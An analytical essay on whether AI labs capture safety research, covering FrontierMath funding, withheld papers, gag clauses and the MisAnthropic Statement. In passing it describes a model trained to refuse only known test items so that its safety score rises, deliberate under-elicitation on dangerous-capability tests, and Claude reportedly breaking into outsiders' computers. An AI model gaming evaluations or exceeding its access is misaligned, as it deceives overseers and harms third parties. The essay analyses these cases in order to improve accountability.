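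Labs also influence what the public learns from the outside evaluators they invite. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with strong external testing. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that labs' reports often mention outside evaluators without explaining what the evaluators did. If the evaluator publishes nothing separately, readers have to rely on the lab's summary.

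### FrontierMath

The best-documented case of a lab paying for a benchmark is FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished math problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Earlier models solved less than 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Fortune (2025) reported in January that OpenAI had funded the test, and that its role became widely known after one of Epoch's contractors complained online.

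Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms under which OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but not who owned the problems or had access to the solutions.

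More than 60 mathematicians helped write the FrontierMath problems, and according to a forum post cited by The Decoder, they did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch says its contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* and wrote that "we should have negotiated harder" for the right to be open with the mathematicians.

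None of this shows that the o3 score was wrong. OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide the model's development. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the 50 problems. That test could reveal only a large discrepancy, because a score on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points if the model's true success rate is 25%.

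The contract also did not let OpenAI block unfavourable results, which makes it weaker evidence of capture than one that did. But it let OpenAI decide when the public would learn who had paid. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose sponsors publicly. It continued to take industry funding, and OpenAI had already commissioned harder problems for the same benchmark.

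### What carries over to safety tests

A lab that has a safety test's questions in advance could train its model to refuse exactly those requests, which would raise its score even if the model still helped with similar ones. Testing the model on questions the lab has not seen would reveal this. For example, the lab's model might refuse 95% of the harmful requests the lab has seen and 80% of equally difficult ones it has not, while rival models refuse 82% and 80% of the same two sets. The lab's model scores 15 points lower on the unseen requests and its rivals score 2 points lower, which suggests that 13 points of the lab's score on the first set come from having seen the requests.

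Keeping test questions hidden does not help if the sponsor influences what the test counts as a failure. People can disagree more easily about whether an AI's advice was dangerous than about whether a mathematical answer is right. Akl and Khamis recount that the tobacco industry had significant input into the American government's method for measuring tar and nicotine. Jeffrey Wigand, a former tobacco executive, argued in 1998 that the method understated what smokers got from ventilated cigarettes by as much as 80%. Keeping the cigarette samples secret from the companies would not have corrected such an understatement.

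OpenAI wanted a high score on FrontierMath, but a lab may prefer a low score on a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because a high one could delay the release or require costly safeguards. The lab could get a low score by giving the model too little time or too few tools. To rule this out, evaluators need to set the time limit and choose the tools themselves.

Lab money can still produce a useful test. Epoch says it approached several potential funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI, and the best models almost completely failed the resulting test, so it was hardly designed to make them look good. It would be fairer if several rival labs paid into a common fund and none of them saw the answers.

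### Worn-out tests and embarrassing results

Labs have a good reason to drop a test when every model scores 98% on it, because it no longer separates a safe model from a slightly less safe one. Stanford HAI reports that many benchmarks are reaching this point. Anyone can check whether this reason applies by looking at the last scores before a lab dropped the test. If they were 97% and then 98%, the lab is probably replacing a test that had stopped being useful, but if they were 75% and then 68%, that can't be the reason. Labs could remove most of the doubt by running both the old and new tests for one release.

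Labs also publish results that embarrass them. xAI corrected an error in its earlier safety reporting when it released Grok 4.1, and Anthropic researchers helped devise the blackmail scenarios that Wang and colleagues used. These cases are evidence against the idea that labs publish only flattering results, though weaker evidence for a lab that sells itself as careful. A harder test is whether labs publish results that would justify delaying or restricting a product they are about to sell. To measure that, researchers would need a list of the tests each lab planned to run, written before anyone knew the scores, because readers can't tell from a lab's reports which results it left out.

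## What is not published and who does not speak

Silence is the hardest sign of capture to measure because a study that never appeared leaves nothing to count. A researcher may decide not to propose a study that would annoy a lab. The lab may stop a study halfway, hold back the finished paper or release it without the unfavorable result. People can also keep quiet about a lab they think is dangerous.

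Most missing work has an innocent explanation. Experiments fail, results turn out dull, and people change jobs before they write anything up. Missing studies point to capture only if unfavourable results go unpublished more often than favourable ones of similar quality. To check this, researchers need a second record to compare with the published papers, ideally one made before anyone knew the results.

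### How medicine found its missing trials

In medicine, drug regulators hold such a record. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that companies had registered with the FDA and compared the agency's view of each trial with what appeared in journals.

| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
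|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA counted 38 of 74 (51%) as positive. The comparison does not show who was responsible for the difference, because companies may have withheld papers or journals may have rejected them.

Lawsuits provided a record besides the published papers for gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that its manufacturer promoted for uses the FDA had not approved, such as preventing migraine. In *Outcome Reporting in Industry-Sponsored Trials of Gabapentin for Off-Label Use*, Vedula, Bero and colleagues (2009) used internal documents on 20 trials, of which the company had published 12. In eight of those 12, the published primary outcome (the main measure of success) differed from the one in the trial's original plan. Of the 21 primary outcomes in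 the plans for the 12 trials, the published papers omitted six and demoted four to secondary outcomes. The papers also presented 12 primary outcomes that were not in the plans.

Swapping outcomes can make a useless drug look effective. If researchers test ten unrelated outcomes and the drug affects none of them, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one result will look statistically significant. A reader who sees only that result cannot know about the other nine.

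Akl and Khamis describe a further comparison of gabapentin trials, in which three of ten papers reported fewer patients than the company's internal research reports. The smaller counts could hide patients who did badly, but they could also come from a different rule about whom to count.

The gabapentin case is a poor guide to how often this happens, because the documents became public only after people had accused the company of wrongdoing. Turner and colleagues' figures are a better guide because they cover all the registered trials of 12 drugs.

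Akl and Khamis cite a study that compared the drug company Eli Lilly's list of its grants with the websites of the health advocacy groups that received them. Only a quarter of the groups disclosed the funding, and none disclosed the amount. If AI labs published every grant, free account and instance of early access to a model that they gave to outsiders, anyone could run the same check on AI safety nonprofits.

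### What Exxon's scientists predicted

A company can publish sound research and still mislead the public. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collects the global warming forecasts that the company's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% of them proved accurate, depending on the test. On average, the forecasts were for warming of 0.20°C per decade, which was about right, and they were as good as those of academic and government scientists.

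*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) found that 83% of peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists and 80% of its internal documents accepted that climate change was real and that people were causing it. Only 12% of its opinion-style advertisements in the New York Times did so, and 81% expressed doubt. ExxonMobil denies that it knew one thing and said another.

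Exxon's scientists published much of their climate work, so anyone looking for missing papers would have found little wrong. But the company told everyone else something different from what its scientists wrote for other scientists. To look for a similar gap at an AI lab, researchers would have to compare its staff's private forecasts about a model with what the lab told customers and lawmakers about that model.

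General warnings about AI risk are a poor substitute for what a company leaves unpublished. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That is far from Exxon's advertisements, which cast doubt on climate science, but a company that lists its shares has a legal incentive to include such warnings, because it can get into trouble for leaving out a serious risk and rarely does for mentioning too many.

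A letter that Anthropic sent to Congress in 2026 would be a better place to look. Claude had broken into outsiders' computers, and in the letter Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic later retreated from this account, and Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The retreat shows that the letter was a mistake, but only notes from the staff who investigated could show whether the letter was more reassuring than what they believed at the time.

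Lawsuits may produce documents of this kind. NPR reports that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, and in American courts each side can usually demand the other's internal records.

### Papers that labs hold back

The best-known report of a lab holding back research is *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (Financial Times, 2025), which drew on interviews with seven current and former Google DeepMind research scientists. They described tougher vetting, more bureaucracy and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release papers that could help competitors or that made its Gemini model look bad beside others. Google DeepMind replied that the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

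This is moderately good evidence that publishing became harder. Seven people gave similar accounts, though anonymously, and the company did not deny changing its rules. It is weaker evidence of capture, because a six-month embargo mainly protects trade secrets. One of the scientists said managers had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to the company disputed this and said it routinely published security flaws after warning those who needed to fix them. If the scientist was right, the lab gave up a chance to embarrass its main competitor, which would fit an unspoken agreement among labs not to expose each other's faults better than it fits simple self-interest.

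OpenAI faced a similar accusation about its economic research. *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* (WIRED, 2025) cited four people who said the company had grown reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025, had told colleagues there was a tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote in an internal message that the company should take responsibility for solving hard problems as well as publishing research on them. OpenAI said its economists did rigorous work, including on where AI might cause disruption.

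Cunningham's message makes this case a little stronger than one based only on unnamed sources. Research on jobs is only marginally part of AI safety, though, and nobody has published the findings that OpenAI allegedly held back, so outsiders can't judge whether they should have been published.

An earlier episode provides stronger evidence of interference with papers. *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Reuters, 2020) draws on internal messages and interviews with researchers. Google had introduced a special review for papers on sensitive topics, and in at least three cases it asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A request about tone, unlike an order to protect secrets, would be hard to explain on security grounds, though three papers are a tiny share of Google's output.

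Review before release is normal at AI labs. Carlsmith, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything about his work there. Some review is desirable, since a paper explaining how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals until the lab fixes the flaw. A lab could address much of the suspicion about this review by printing on every paper the dates it was submitted for internal review and approved. If papers that made the lab look bad took nine months and equally sensitive papers that made it look good took three, security would not explain the difference. The lab would also have to report how many papers it refused, because the published dates would omit these worst cases.

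Stock market listings give reviewers a new reason for caution. Anthropic employees' combined shares are worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR, so a damaging paper could now cost the people who approve it a lot of money. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if safety decisions hurt the company's profits, the share price would react and investors would have reason to pressure the company.

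### Promises not to criticise

Some former employees have stayed silent because they signed a contract. Vox (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned, and that they could not mention the promise. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised, said the company had never taken anyone's shares back, and released former staff from the terms. The contracts and the apology make this the best-documented case of enforced silence at a frontier lab.

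The evidence about Anthropic is thinner. *What could be more topical on the EAF* repeats a critic's allegation that Anthropic also put secret non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and dropped them only after the outcry over OpenAI's. An Anthropic co-founder had described the agreements as ambiguous, but the critic cites former employees who say the clauses were explicit.

Non-disparagement clauses are common in American severance agreements, so finding one at a lab is weak evidence that its research is captured. Threatening to take away shares that people had already earned is much less common. With or without such a threat, these clauses make the silence of former employees useless as evidence. If 50 people leave a lab and two of them criticise it, the other 48 may be content, bound by contract or too busy to comment.

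California's SB 53 now protects some lab employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but it does not give them a right to publish their research. A regulator could therefore learn of a problem that other safety researchers never hear about.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse Anthropic of warning that AI which builds better AI could escape human control, while racing to build it first. They say the company uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, has quietly weakened its safety pledges and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

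The organiser was the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CAIS also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. CAIS's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), calls the signatories "a rare coalition". The first list had about 90 names, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel prizewinning economist Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal, a top mathematics prize. Guillaume Verdon, who wants companies to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who wants them to stop. About 430 people had signed by the next evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026).

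Many leaders of AI safety organisations signed the statement, including the heads of CAIS, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ControlAI and the French Center for AI Security. The Future of Life Institute, whose founder and chief executive both signed, promoted it the same day in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Nobody on the first list of signatories gave METR, Redwood Research or Epoch AI as an affiliation. METR and Redwood need labs' cooperation for some of their work, and Epoch takes money from large labs.

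According to a second-hand report, CAIS's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, said that some safety groups agreed with the statement but did not sign it because they feared for their relationships or funding. The fear would be understandable, since much of the field's expected money depends on the price of Anthropic's shares.

Hendrycks's claim is still weak evidence. A nonprofit director who thinks the statement is unfair may find it easier to tell him that she is worried about her funding than to tell him he is wrong. Like most campaigners, he also has a reason to believe in silent supporters. TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* describes how he became an adviser to xAI, a rival of Anthropic, after he emailed Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who has now signed the statement too. Hendrycks accepted a token salary of one dollar and no shares, so money is unlikely to explain his criticism of Anthropic.

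Hendrycks made a similar claim in 2023, when CAIS organised a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction. In The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, he called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which shows that influential people were willing to say such things once others would join them. But at least one signatory, Altman, had been warning about superhuman AI in public since 2015.

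The groups that did not sign the MisAnthropic Statement may simply disagree with it. Signing meant accepting several charges. If a director had an 80% chance of agreeing with each of four charges independently, she would accept all four only 41% of the time. Her answers would probably be correlated, which would raise that figure, but many people with serious doubts about Anthropic would still refuse to sign. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, argues that a lab can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires.

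Evaluators have another reason to refuse, because their judgments of a lab's safety claims will be more believable if they have not joined a campaign against that lab. Other groups may not have wanted to be listed alongside Verdon, or may not have been invited.

Anthropic's leaders deny that they want silence. In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, Amodei wrote that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society". NPR reports that on the day of the listing he promised that the company would not bend to business pressure and would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. A spokesperson repeated the "race to the top" argument to Nolan in response to safety critics in general. These statements don't settle whether nonprofits are afraid, because employees and other donors will decide where most of the new money goes.

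Public statements are better evidence. METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report in October but agreed that the risk was low. The heads of CAIS and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed the statement, although in March neither organisation had a published policy against gifts from lab employees. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon the day after he resigned, according to The State of AI.

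These cases show that some people do speak publicly about Anthropic, but they are weaker evidence about the rest of the field, because those who speak may be those who risk the least. Hubinger leads a team and would be hard to replace, and METR is well known enough that refusing it access would make news. A junior researcher at a small nonprofit has neither protection. Steven Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed", but his acquaintances are not a random sample either.

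Asking the same groups to sign equally harsh statements about several labs could help separate fear from disagreement. If groups that hoped for donations from Anthropic's staff signed the statements about OpenAI and xAI but not the one about Anthropic, while groups with no such hopes signed all three, fear of losing funding would be a plausible explanation. But the groups that declined might instead sincerely prefer Anthropic, and its staff might support them for that reason.

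### Counting people who keep quiet

A list experiment could measure hidden fear at AI safety nonprofits, as well as what lab staff privately believe. Nonprofit staff would be randomly split into two groups. The first would report how many of four harmless statements, such as "I have taught a course", apply to them. The second would do the same with those four plus a sensitive one: "My organisation has kept quiet about a problem at an AI lab to protect its funding or access." Averages of 2.1 and 2.5 would imply that the sensitive statement applies to about 40% of the nonprofits' staff.

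A precise answer would require a large sample for a small field. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 1, a margin of error of 10 percentage points would require about 770 people in each group.

Better lists reduce that number. If two of the harmless statements are "I mostly work from home" and "I mostly work in an office", nearly everyone will agree with exactly one of them, so counts vary less. With a standard deviation of 0.6, about 280 people in each group would be enough. Opposed statements also protect privacy, because few people will agree with all five statements and so reveal their answer to the sensitive one. Researchers can halve the numbers again by giving both groups the same two lists and adding the sensitive statement to a different list for each group, so that everyone helps to estimate both averages.

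A longer list might raise people's counts by itself. To prevent this, the first group should get a fifth statement that applies to almost nobody, such as "I have worked in Antarctica".

Even a precise estimate that 40% had kept quiet about a problem at a lab could mislead, because people in small fields avoid offending all sorts of colleagues. The researchers should therefore run a second experiment about keeping quiet over a problem at another nonprofit or a philanthropic funder. If 40% had done that too, the silence about labs would look like ordinary caution, whereas a figure of only 10% would make labs a special case. The experiment would also measure what people believe about the risk of speaking, which they could fear even if no lab or donor had ever punished anyone.

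### Registering studies before the results

To track unpublished research, AI safety could copy medicine's trial registers. Before starting a study, a researcher who took a lab's money, computing power or special access would record the question, the planned tests, the funder and anyone with the right to review the paper. Two years later, anybody could look up what happened to the study. The invented figures below show why the register should include studies with other funding, and why someone has to see the unpublished results.

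| Funder | Favourable results left unpublished | Unfavourable results left unpublished | All results left unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 6 of 30 (20%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Others | 7 of 30 (23%) | 8 of 30 (27%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |

The last column alone is weak evidence, because chance could explain the gap between 40% and 25%, and lab projects might fail more often. The difference between favourable and unfavourable results is much harder to explain innocently, because it hardly exists among studies with other funding. To find this difference, researchers would have to deposit their results with a trusted outsider, whether or not they wrote a paper.

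Labs would object that a public register tells competitors what they are working on. To address this, the register's keeper could seal sensitive entries for a year or two, showing only the date and the funder. A more awkward problem is that AI researchers often try something for a week and drop it, so having to register every attempt would waste their time. Registration could reasonably start with larger projects, such as outside tests of a model before its release, where the lab and the evaluator already agree on a plan.

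A register works only if people use it. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under American law. Only 41% met the one-year deadline, and 36% had reported no results. Companies complied more often than universities. A register of AI safety research might therefore show that academics leave as much unpublished as the labs do, which would count as evidence against capture.

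No register can include a study that nobody proposed. The nearest substitute would be an annual, anonymous survey asking researchers which projects they had considered and abandoned, and why. Answers such as "the lab would not give us the data" and "we did not want to upset the lab" would at least distinguish lack of access from fear. Funders with no stake in a lab could then offer to pay for the abandoned projects.
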